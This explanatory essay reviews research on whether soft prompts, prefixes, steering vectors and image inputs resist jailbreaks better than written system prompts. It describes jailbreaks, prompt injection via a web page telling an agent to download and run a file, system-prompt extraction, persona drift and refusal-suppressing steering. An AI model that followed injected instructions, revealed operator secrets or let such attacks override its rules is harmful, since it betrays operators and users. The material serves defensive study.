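# Do soft prompts, steering vectors and image embeddings resist jailbreaks better than text prompts?

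## What does it mean to instruct a model without text?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one piece at a time. Operators, the companies that run products built on these models, control them mainly through written instructions. They put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before anything the user types, but the model may not follow them. Users have found many ways to get models to violate such instructions. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer or operator forbids.

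Text is only one way to condition a model, though. A model represents everything internally as lists of numbers, and someone with the right access can supply those numbers directly. Researchers have done this with learned "soft prompts", trained prefixes, and steering vectors that shift the model's internal state. Images also reach the model as numbers. None of these signals has to correspond to a sentence, and "non-textual channel" here refers to any of them. Some researchers expect such signals to be harder to override than a written rule, because a user can't quote them back or argue that they don't apply in this case. Whether this is true depends a good deal on the channel and on who else can write to it.

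### One question, five instructions

Suppose a supermarket runs a shopping assistant and wants it to stay off the subject of medicine. A customer types: "My knee hurts, which painkiller should I take?" The supermarket could try to make the model decline in any of these ways:

- Write "Do not give medical advice" in the system prompt.
- Collect a few hundred medical questions, each with a polite refusal, and have a computer search for a soft prompt: say, twenty vectors that make those refusals likely when they stand in front of the question.
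- Run the same search for a prefix, which supplies vectors at every layer of the model instead of only at the input.
- Run the model on matched examples of refusing and answering, record its internal state each time, and add the average difference back in as a steering vector whenever the model replies.
- Put a picture in front of the question that has the same effect. Few operators would bother. Images matter here mostly because users send them.

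Only the system prompt contains a rule that the customer can argue against. A customer who suspects there is one can claim that the shop has lifted it, or that the question is for a novel.

### Where each signal enters

The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands or more. It looks up each token in a table to get an embedding, which in a large model is a vector of thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains what happens next in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the sum of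 the outputs of the layers so far. GPT-3 has 96 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the model compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors of earlier positions, and mixes in those positions' "value" vectors according to how well each key matches the query. This is how a rule at the top of a conversation can affect an answer a thousand tokens later.

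A system prompt enters at the model's input layer, where its tokens get their embeddings from the same table as the user's tokens. Only formatting markers set the system prompt apart as more authoritative, and chat models defer to it (when they do) because developers trained them to.

Ordinary prompting means choosing tokens P to put before the input X so as to raise the probability of the right output Y, written Pr(Y | [P; X]). The embeddings of P have to come from the model's table. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced soft prompts, whose embeddings can be any numbers. Lester and colleagues froze the model and changed only P by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in the direction that reduces the error. For the largest version of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five slots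 contains 20,480 numbers, or 4,096 per slot. Even a single slot gave that model strong results on a set of language-understanding tasks. The team also looked up which vocabulary words were closest to the learned vectors. When training had started from the names of the answer categories, those names tended to remain among the closest words, but the team could not interpret the learned prompts beyond that.

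A prefix also sets activations in the model's higher layers. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) defines it in terms of hᵢ, the activations at position i across all layers, which in practice are the keys and values that later positions attend to. At a prefix position, the model computes nothing and uses a row of trained numbers instead, so hᵢ = P[i]. At every other position, hᵢ = LM(zᵢ, earlier h), the model's usual computation from the token zᵢ and what came before. Gradient descent again trains the numbers while the model stays fixed.

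These options nest inside one another. Every text prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors all come from the embedding table. Every soft prompt at the start of the input produces keys and values that a prefix of the same length could store directly. The reverse does not hold, and *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein and Ruoss, 2025) confirmed by experiment that soft prefixes can shift activations in ways that real tokens cannot. Anyone who can set vectors directly, including an attacker with that access, therefore has more options than someone who can only type.

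Researchers invented these methods to adapt one model to many tasks efficiently, so the methods' early successes are not evidence about security. Some of the advantage over written instructions also arose because the models were weak. Li and Liang found that plain instructions failed with GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) had the same trouble when they asked GPT-2 to label parts of sentences, so they switched to a learned prefix. Current models follow written instructions far better than GPT-2 did.

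Steering vectors change a model's residual stream as it runs, without changing the input. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" recording from the "Love" one. The model normally completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but when they added the difference vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." The method needs no training and can work with a single pair of prompts.

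A vector computed from a single pair is noisy, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) averages over many pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, one matching the desired behaviour and one matching its opposite. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations at these letters, the steering vector is v = average of (a⁺ − a⁻). Steering means replacing an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α steers toward the opposite behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses the same formula and also tests random vectors of equal length as a control, because a large enough push in any direction might change what a model does. Some researchers find steering vectors by gradient descent, but the term usually means a computed difference.

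The position where a steering vector is added also matters. Turner and colleagues added theirs near the start of the prompt, so it could affect the answer only through attention. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the user's prompt, so it directly changed the residual stream of each token the model generated. System prompts, soft prompts and prefixes can affect those tokens only through attention.

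Images enter a language model at the same point as soft prompts, as vectors rather than text. LLaVA, an open model introduced by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, passes a picture through a separate image encoder to get features Z, then multiplies them by a trained matrix W. The result, H = W·Z, is a sequence of vectors the same size as word embeddings, which the language model processes alongside the text. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, had already trained an image encoder to feed a language model whose weights stayed fixed, and called this a kind of "image-conditional prefix tuning". The comparison is apt, except that a tuned prefix is the same for every input, while these vectors change with the picture. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a review of vision-language models, likewise describes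 LLaVA's image features as extra prefix tokens.

| Channel | Point of entry | Origin | Who can write to it in an ordinary deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Input, through the embedding table | A person writes it | The operator |
| Soft prompt | Input, as free vectors | Gradient descent | Whoever hosts the model |
| Prefix | Keys and values at every layer | Gradient descent | Whoever hosts the model |
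| Steering vector | Residual stream, often at one middle layer | Difference of average activations | Whoever hosts the model |
| Image | Input, through an image encoder | A camera, a screen or a person, or an optimiser working on the pixels | Any user who can upload, and anyone whose pictures the model processes |

An operator that rents a model through an interface for text and images can't install a soft prompt, a prefix or a steering vector unless the host offers that service, and neither can the public. Images are the only non-textual input that commercial assistants routinely accept from the public.

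### What a sentence has and a vector lacks

The propositional content of a sentence is the part that a reader can state, deny, obey or quote. Philosophers distinguish it from force, which is how a speaker uses the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut", which share the proposition that the door is shut. A speaker uses the first to command it and the second to assert it. Some linguists think that orders instead express a property, which is added to the listener's to-do list. This difference matters little here, because on either view the listener has something definite to refuse.

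An attacker can therefore dispute a written rule in two ways. The supermarket's customer can challenge its content ("this isn't medical advice, it's a shopping question") or its force ("that line was only an example of a rule"). A steering vector makes no statement that could be disputed in either way. Turner and colleagues made one by subtracting the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly". The two sentences contradict each other, but the difference between their activations is a direction in space and is neither true nor false. It still changes the model's behaviour. With a similar vector, made from the single word "weddings", GPT-2-XL brought up weddings in over 90% of its continuations, against about 2% without it.

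The vector is plainly about weddings, so it may well have content in a broad sense. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that maps and pictures don't fit naturally into sentence-shaped propositions, and suggests a broader category for interpreting AI systems. But content of this broader kind doesn't give anyone a line to quote or deny, so the narrow, propositional sense is the one that matters for jailbreaks. Content in the narrow sense isn't limited to the text channel. A photograph of a sign reading "staff only" has propositional content, even though it reaches the model as an image.

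### Who is attacking, and from where

Willison (2024), the software developer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. In his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection depends on an application joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt. The usage here differs slightly. A jailbreak comes from the user and may target the operator's rules as well as the developer's, while prompt injection means hostile instructions in material that the model processes for an honest user. Willison reports a simple case of prompt injection in which a web page contained instructions for a computer-operating agent to download and launch a file.

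NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. Four levels of capability are enough for comparing the channels.

The weakest attacker has black-box access, meaning they can only type inputs and read outputs, but they can usually try as many times as they like.

Another attacker can type and upload images. In *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Das, Jawad and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who sends text and pictures, sees the replies and has no access to the model's parameters. This attacker may still have prepared the picture using another model whose weights are public. Someone who plants text or images on a web page has much the same powers as these two attackers, but cannot see the reply.

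A supplier provides a component that the operator installs, such as a ready-made steering vector or soft prompt. The supplier may never send the model a message. The OECD's summary of the NIST scheme lists supply chain attacks among the threats to generative AI.

The strongest attacker has the weights and white-box access, so they can inspect every activation. It makes little difference against this attacker whether the operator's rule was a sentence or a vector, because someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave out the line of code that adds the vector as easily as they can delete the system prompt. Any advantage of non-textual defences would therefore have to be against the other three attackers.

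### Keeping score

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge, usually another language model, counts as successful. Das and colleagues had two models rate each reply for harm from 1 to 5, kept the higher rating, and counted 4 or above as a success. Under this rule, a reply rated 3 by one judge and 4 by the other is a success, but it would be a failure if the ratings were averaged. Success rates from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare, even when the attacks are the same.

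A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading. If an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so a fair test also measures over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model turns down, such as a supermarket customer's question about which aisle the plasters are in. Steering can also lower the attack success rate by damaging the model's output. Panickssery and colleagues found that large values of α degraded the quality of the text, and a judge will rarely call gibberish harmful.

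## Why might an instruction without words be harder to override?

The supermarket's written rule against medical advice can fail in several ways. A customer might talk the model out of it, or the conversation might run so long that the rule loses its grip. The model might repeat the rule to the customer, or the customer might type something that passes for a message from the shop. Anyone who expects a vector to do better is making four separate claims:

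- Later text can't contradict it.
- A long conversation doesn't dilute it.
- The model can't recite it to the user.
- Typed text can't forge it.

Of these claims, only the one about recitation follows directly from the lack of words, since a vector contains no sentence for the model to quote. The claim about contradiction follows partly from it. A vector contains no statement for a customer to deny, but the customer can still type text that pushes the model's internal state in the opposite direction.

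How easily a user can dilute or forge an instruction depends mainly on whether it shares a channel with the user's text, not on whether it contains words. If a host gave operators a separate input with a fixed influence on the model, an English sentence sent through it would be just as hard to forge or dilute as a vector. Soft prompts are the opposite case, because they have no words but are in the same sequence as the user's tokens. Nobody can type a soft prompt's exact vectors, which generally aren't in the embedding table, but a user who uploads an image isn't limited to that table.

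### How written rules fail

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested written rules on 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human, then tried to obtain the code by sending messages as an ordinary user. The written prohibition failed at least once on 296 models, about four-fifths of the total. Another 50 had not revealed the code when the team reported its results, and the team discarded the other 17. Because a single leak counted as a failure and the catalogue includes cheap models and role-play variants, the result doesn't show how often a leading model would reveal the code. The test also used a harmless secret rather than dangerous content.

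This is unsurprising, because a transformer has no built-in separation between the system prompt, the user's input and its own reply (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023, *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*). Training a model to defer to the system prompt helps, but it can fail on attacks that the training didn't anticipate. Serpa and colleagues also cite 2026 research which found that models infer a text's source from how it sounds rather than from its role label. If so, an attacker could forge an instruction largely by imitating the style of a real one.

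Models also tend to follow written instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), two chatbots talked to each other, each with its own system prompt. After eight rounds, the researchers tested whether one of them still followed its prompt and found significant drift. They suspected that the model pays less attention to its first tokens as the conversation grows. Meta had already encountered the problem while training its open model Llama 2, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes a fix called Ghost Attention, which trains the model on dialogues where the instruction appears only in the first turn but the final reply still follows it. The trained model kept attending strongly to the system message for more of the dialogue. The problem persists in newer models. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026)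 cites work from the same year in which compliance fell with conversation length across several model architectures.

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona became more like the same models without one as the dialogue went on. Their safety behaviour also moved back towards the default, which in this case made them safer. Long conversations therefore seem to weaken what the operator added more than what the developer trained in. The supermarket's rule is stricter than the default, so the same drift would make the model less likely to follow it.

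If a system prompt leaks, an attacker can tailor arguments against its instructions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts a paraphrase of the prompt as leakage, as well as an exact copy. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, warns developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. In *Just Ask* (2026), a system prompt that forbade disclosure and described the known types of attack reduced extraction by only 18.4%.

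Moving the rule closer to the answer can counter fading, but it may make leakage worse. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) tested a system prompt placed after a long hostile input. This worked well as a defence, but the model, Gemma-3-27B, tended to repeat the prompt before answering. The paper recommends intervening on the model's activations when leakage matters.

Several teams have tried to make the system prompt unreadable. *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues) replaces it with a proxy optimised directly in the embedding space, and *You Can't Steal Nothing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores it as internal vectors. In tests reported in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024), extraction attacks often recovered ordinary system prompts in full. In one example, an attack on the obfuscated version of a prompt produced only a short role-play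 reply without the critical instructions.

But even an unreadable signal has visible effects. *PromptKeeper* (2024) reports that attackers can reconstruct details of a prompt from a model's answers to ordinary questions. The supermarket's customers could similarly work out the rule from polite refusals to discuss a knee, a headache and a cough.

Resistance to jailbreaks also depends on the text of the system prompt in ways that an operator would struggle to predict. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks against seven open models with no special system prompt, then reused them after giving each model a system prompt that described a personality, such as a conscientious one. None of these prompts concerned safety, and without a jailbreak the models complied with none of the harmful requests. With one attack,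 the success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%. With another, the rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% under the most favourable personality. No personality was consistently safe. The conscientious prompt, for example, raised the success rate against Llama-2-7B by 56 points for one attack, 4 for another and 0 for the third.

Park and colleagues tested small models from 2023 and 2024, and they varied the personality prompts added to safety-trained models, not the wording of a safety rule. Their explanation is still relevant. Researchers have found a "refusal direction" in the residual stream, which separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. The personality prompts shifted the model along a similar direction, and its position along that direction strongly predicted whether a jailbreak would work. An operator who could set that position directly wouldn't have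 to guess which wording would produce it. This would make the setting more precise, but it could still be easy to override.

### What a prefix does inside attention

The claim about dilution can be checked with arithmetic, at least for a single attention layer. Consider one position in the text, whose query vector gets a score sⱼ against the key at each content position j. "Content" here means everything except the prefix. Attention turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

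Aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(s)

The layer's output t is the average of the content's value vectors, using these weights. Now put one prefix vector in front, with score u and value w. The numerators for the content stay the same, but every denominator gains the term exp(u). The prefix therefore receives the share

p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + Σ exp(s))

and each content weight shrinks from Aⱼ to (1 − p)Aⱼ. The new output is

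t′ = (1 − p)t + pw

Petrov and colleagues derived this formula. The output is a weighted mix of what the layer would have produced without the prefix and the prefix's value, w. The prefix determines the direction of w, but the prefix's share of the mix, p, also depends on the rest of the context. With several prefix positions, p is their combined share, and w is the average of their values weighted by the attention each one gets.

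Suppose a prefix has five positions, each with an attention score 5 higher than that of every content token. Since e⁵ is about 148, each position counts as much as 148 content tokens, and all five count as much as 742. Against 45 content tokens, the prefix gets 742/(742 + 45), or about 94% of the attention. Against 4,995, it gets 742/(742 + 4,995), or about 13%. To keep its 94% in the longer conversation, its scores would have to exceed the content's by about 9.7.

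Attention scores vary across real content. If a layer gives most of a conversation low scores, the prefix keeps a larger share of attention, and if an attacker finds text that scores highly, that share falls faster. Training can also give a prefix unusually high scores, which is an advantage over a written prompt, whose author can only choose among words. But a trained prefix still competes with the rest of the conversation for attention. The same formula applies to soft prompts, whose vectors come from gradient descent, and to written system prompts, whose vectors come from the embedding table.

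Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, argue that this competition for attention is the main reason prefix tuning works poorly on modern models. A prefix that is long relative to the input takes most of the attention, and a relatively short one gets very little. They avoid this by adding the prefix's contribution to the attention output after the weights have been calculated. In one test, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer questions about dates, with one example per answer category. Ordinary prefix tuning reached 21.3% accuracy and the modified version 71.2%. However, they didn't vary the length of the input, and the modified version is also more flexible in other ways, so the algebra supports the case for dilution more strongly than this result does.

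Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a parallel result for text in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. If a written prompt is much shorter than the task, it is unlikely to make a model succeed where it failed without the prompt. If the prompt is much longer than the task, the model tends to copy the same answer from the prompt for every question of the same length.

Unlike a prefix, a steering vector added at every position doesn't have to compete for attention. The operator fixes its strength, so it has the same size at token 5,000 as at token 50. A vector added only near the start of the prompt, like Turner and colleagues', competes for attention as a prefix does. Even a vector of constant size doesn't guarantee constant behaviour, because the conversation contributes to the same residual stream. Only tests on long inputs can show how much of the effect survives.

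Steering during generation is therefore the only one of these three non-textual methods that counters dilution by design. Soft prompts and prefixes are subject to dilution, as text is.

### What soft prompts and prefixes can express

A channel also has to be able to produce the behaviour the operator wants. Prefixes can produce the widest range of behaviours of the methods that work through attention. They can do anything soft prompts can, because a prefix that stores a soft prompt's keys and values makes the model behave exactly as the soft prompt would, whatever the user types next.

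In a causal language model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so later text can't alter what the model computed for the soft prompt. The same is true of a written system prompt at the start of the input. Even when a user seems to have cancelled the system prompt, its keys and values are unchanged. The user's text has changed only how much weight later positions give them and what else the model combines them with.

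A soft prompt cannot reproduce every prefix, because a prefix can have any vectors at the tenth layer, while a soft prompt can have only those that the first nine layers produce from its embeddings. Li and Liang found that performance dropped significantly under this restriction, when they trained only the embeddings.

Soft prompts can produce a wider range of behavior than text prompts. Petrov and colleagues started LLaMA-7B with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and got 24,426 different completions. When they replaced the token with a single free vector and varied it, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions, without searching exhaustively. Genewein and Ruoss trained small networks to predict coin flips and then adapted them to a coin with a known bias. A soft prompt of six vectors did better than the best possible six-token text prompt. But it couldn't fully adapt the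 networks to a mixture of two coins, which suggests there are limits to what free vectors can make a network do.

Petrov and colleagues explain one source of such limits. Within a layer, a prefix multiplies every content weight by the same factor, 1 − p, so a word that attends twice as much to one earlier word as to another still does so after the prefix is added. The prefix can only push the layer's output in the direction of its own values. The researchers trained a tiny one-layer model to sort numbers in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Retraining all the weights gave 85% accuracy, but a prefix gave 0%, because the model still attended to the smallest numbers first.

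Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. A model trained on four tasks without being told which one to perform reached at least 90% on each when given the right prefix. In a larger model, a prefix could combine two known skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. On a counting task that needed a new skill, a prefix reached only 1%, while LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights, reached 92% with the same number of trainable parameters. Petrov and colleagues concluded that a prefix mostly selects among things a model can already do.

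Wang and colleagues dispute part of this account. They compared attention patterns in the final layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B before and after prefix tuning, excluding attention to the prefix itself, and found that the patterns had changed significantly. The two results are compatible because the limit applies to the layer where a prefix enters, and Petrov and colleagues had themselves shown that a changed output from one layer can alter the attention pattern in the next. These changes can add up in a model with dozens of layers. Wang and colleagues' attention maps come from only one example in each of two datasets, but the algebra also suggests that a prefix can redirect a large model's attention.

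Even with this correction, a prefix can still be understood as selecting among skills the model already has. Safety training has already taught chat models to refuse, so a defensive prefix only has to make refusal more likely. But an attacker's text can select from the same set of skills. Petrov and colleagues took the success of adversarial prompts as a sign that alignment training had masked harmful abilities without removing them. A prefix doesn't remove them either, so a user's text may still bring them back if it receives enough of the attention.

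## Can typed text reproduce or cancel what a steering vector does?

An attacker could try to use typed text to reproduce a steering vector, for instance by finding words that switch off refusal as well as a vector can. They could also try to cancel a vector the operator has added. A theorem from 2026 rules out exact reproduction, but this gives defenders less protection than it seems to.

### Why no prompt matches a steered state

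Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely (with probability one) puts a model in an internal state that no text prompt can produce. The argument starts from the fact that prompts are countable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens, a huge but finite number. Each prompt puts the residual stream, at a given layer and position, in exactly one state. The reachable states are therefore isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and they leave nearly all of it empty.

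Write r(s) for the state after prompt s, and suppose the operator adds a vector v at the last token only. Another prompt s′ reproduces the steered state only if

r(s′) = r(s) + v, or equivalently v = r(s′) − r(s)

So for each pair of prompts, exactly one vector would change the first prompt's state into the second's. There are finitely many pairs, so a vector drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of matching any of these vectors. Mishra and colleagues prove the same for random vectors added at every token.

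Most real steering vectors are differences between average activations rather than random directions, so they depend on the same weights as the unsteered states they might match. The proof therefore treats the squared distance between a steered state and an unsteered one as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper constructs one choice of weights for which the distance is non-zero, which is enough to show that a match has probability zero. It has to assume that the example prompts used to compute the vector vary in length and wording, as they do in practice.

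An adversary could also pick two prompts and set v to the exact difference between their states. Adding v to one prompt's state then makes it match the other's at one token, but the steered and unsteered runs almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem sets no minimum distance between a steered state and the nearest state a prompt can reach. Like prompts, fractions are countable, and almost no point on a ruler is exactly a fraction, yet there are fractions as close as anyone likes to every point. Prompts of limited length can't get that close to every state, but the theorem doesn't rule out near matches, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round activations to a limited set of values.

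### What happened on real models

Mishra and colleagues looked for matching prompts on three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that suppresses refusal, with ten harmful requests, and one that produces an "evil" persona, with ten ordinary questions.

Their main test goes through a prompt position by position and tries every token in the vocabulary until one gives the right activation. It recovered the original prompt every time from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for all models and prompts. When the researchers settled for the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it does without steering.

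This search only covers prompts of the same length as the original, so the team also tried longer ones that began with up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests. If these prompts worked by imitating the vector, adding examples should have brought the activations closer to the steered ones. In Llama, the activations moved further away while the attack success rate rose, and in the other two models the distance increased only slightly. The prompts were therefore getting past refusal in some way other than imitating the vector.

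In an even simpler test, the team told Llama-3.2-1B to copy out a steered answer. It did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match the ones steering had produced.

### Why attackers don't need an exact match

The theorem is about internal states, but an attacker only cares about the output. A state consists of thousands of continuous numbers, and the model uses it to choose the next token from a limited set. Whole regions of the state space must therefore lead to the same token, so a prompt only has to produce a state in the right region.

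Steering vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used seven kinds of prompt to build vectors from the same data. Cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, but on average the vectors were about equally effective.

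Text can also come close to a steering vector's effect on at least some behaviours. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, found that text could reproduce almost all of a vector's effect for answering in German, but only part of it for suppressing refusal.

Mishra and colleagues draw a narrower lesson from their theorem, which holds up well. Researchers often show that steering can break a model's safety training and conclude that users could do it too, and this doesn't follow. A version of Llama-3-8B that had been through adversarial training on its internal activations resisted a simple text attack every time, while steering still got 91% of harmful requests through. (The team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which tends to overstate harm.)

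The theorem doesn't rule out an attacker using typed text to overcome a defender's steering vector. At most, it implies that the attacker can't return a steered model to exactly the state it would have had without steering. But any state that produces the forbidden answer is enough for the attacker.

### Prompts steer too

Written instructions and steering vectors are more alike than the theorem implies. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes prompting as a form of steering. Heyman and Vandeputte take an answer that a model wrote under an instruction, then run the model on the same answer without the instruction. The difference between the activations with and without the instruction is, in effect, a vector that the instruction added at each token.

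This vector varies from token to token. When Heyman and Vandeputte instructed Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the push was strong at some tokens of the answer and close to zero at others. An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token. At the layer where it was added, it left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, though the gap narrowed in later layers. Heyman and Vandeputte then trained an intervention that acts at every layer and adjusts its strength to each token. From layer 10 onwards, it reproduced the prompt's effect more closely than another prompt asking for the same trait did.

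A jailbreak is a prompt, so it also adds a vector to the residual stream at each token. The attacker can't choose that vector directly, but can keep rewording the text until it has the desired effect.

In the other direction, *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows that a vector can do exactly what a prompt does for a single attention head, under certain conditions. Adding a word to the prompt gives later tokens one more key and value to attend to. Changing an existing token's activation can have the same effect on the head's output if some change to that token alters how much attention it attracts without altering the value it passes on. The result assumes the rest of the context stays fixed, and a vector that matches for one query needn't match for another. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the errors tended to grow as the prompt got longer or as more tokens were steered. Zhu and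 Zhu don't claim that the equivalence extends to a whole model.

They also found that steering can work much as a prompt does, by influencing the response early on. Steering only the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's general abilities. In one example, the model began with "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering. Steering only once is convenient for operators, but the vector's effect then has to compete with the user's text for attention, so steering loses its advantage in long conversations.

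### How much text offsets a vector

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how text and steering trade off. They asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, such as a statement typical of a psychopath. Before each question they placed up to 128 examples of answers that fitted the persona, and they steered towards or away from the persona at various strengths. A simple formula predicted the results:

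log-odds of the persona's answer = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Log-odds are zero when both answers are equally likely, and positive when the persona's answer is more likely. The model's initial leaning is b, the steering strength is m and the number of examples is N. The constants a, γ and α are fitted to the data. Steering and text each add a term to the log-odds.

With invented numbers, let b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N examples contribute √N. Without steering, the model reaches even odds after 16 examples. It needs 36 if the operator's vector subtracts 2, and 64 if the vector subtracts 4. The attack therefore requires more examples, but the vector doesn't prevent it.

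The number of examples the formula predicted for this crossover correlated with the observed number at 0.97. With very many examples, the model almost always gave the persona's answer, whatever the steering strength. The pattern no longer holds when steering is very strong, and Bigelow and colleagues' vectors had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The experiments also used yes-or-no questions, which are much simpler than a real jailbreak.

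A formula like this predicts the model's answers, which are what a jailbreak has to change. It doesn't show that text and steering produce the same internal states, and Mishra and colleagues are right to object that they don't.

A short instruction can also work against a vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday subjects while a vector pushed it towards an unrelated topic throughout the answer. In 3.8% of answers, the model interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and then did better. It never restarted this way in nearly 8,000 trials without steering. Adding a sentence that told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%.

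This shows that text can partly cancel a vector that is still active, though most answers didn't recover even with the extra sentence. The sentence made the model try again more often, but didn't make each attempt more likely to succeed. Without the sentence, four smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time. The vectors in this study pulled the model away from its task, whereas a defensive vector pushes it towards refusing, which the model may be less likely to correct. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same resistance could interfere with steering meant to make a model safer, because the model can't distinguish it from other steering.

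### What different jailbreaks have in common

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that different jailbreaks move a model in similar directions, so a single vector might counter many of them. They collected 26 types of jailbreak, including role-play, requests in unusual formats and strings of nonsense characters. For each type that worked, they averaged the difference between a model's activations on harmful requests with and without the jailbreak. In the four models most open to jailbreaks, the resulting vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66.

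The team then subtracted the vectors while the models processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. Depending on the vector and the model, the average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, even though most of the jailbreaks were of a different type from the one used to derive the vector. Subtracting random vectors of the same length lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. Subtracting the jailbreak vectors also reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test, by up to 2.8 points in three of these models and by 16 points in the fourth, Qwen 14B.

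Part of the shared component is a weaker internal signal that the request is harmful. When Ball and colleagues removed this part from the vectors before subtracting them, far more jailbreaks succeeded in most models. In Vicuna 13B, for example, 48% succeeded instead of 2%. Removing it made almost no difference in MPT 7B, so jailbreaks must also work in other ways. The attacks were written before the defence existed, and an attacker who knew about the vector could look for text that avoids the shared component or pushes harder along it.

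Suppose each request has a refusal score, its position along the refusal direction, and the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 4. The operator adds a steering vector that raises every score by 3.

| Request | Score without steering | Score with steering | Result with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6 | 9 | Refuses |
| Harmful, with a jailbreak | 2 | 5 | Refuses |
| Harmful, with a stronger jailbreak | 0 | 3 | Answers |
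| Harmless | 1.5 | 4.5 | Refuses |

Steering stops the first jailbreak, which would otherwise have worked. An attacker now has to lower the harmful request's score by 5 instead of 2 to get it answered. The stronger jailbreak lowers it by 6, so it still works. The model has also started refusing a harmless request. Raising the push from 3 to 5 would stop the stronger jailbreak too, but the model would then refuse every request that scores above −1 without steering.

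In real models, a single score can't fully explain whether a jailbreak works. Ball and colleagues found no clear relation between how far a jailbreak lowered the harmfulness signal and how often it worked. But the trade-off holds whatever the exact numbers, as long as the vector adds the same amount to every request, because it then moves harmful and harmless requests together.

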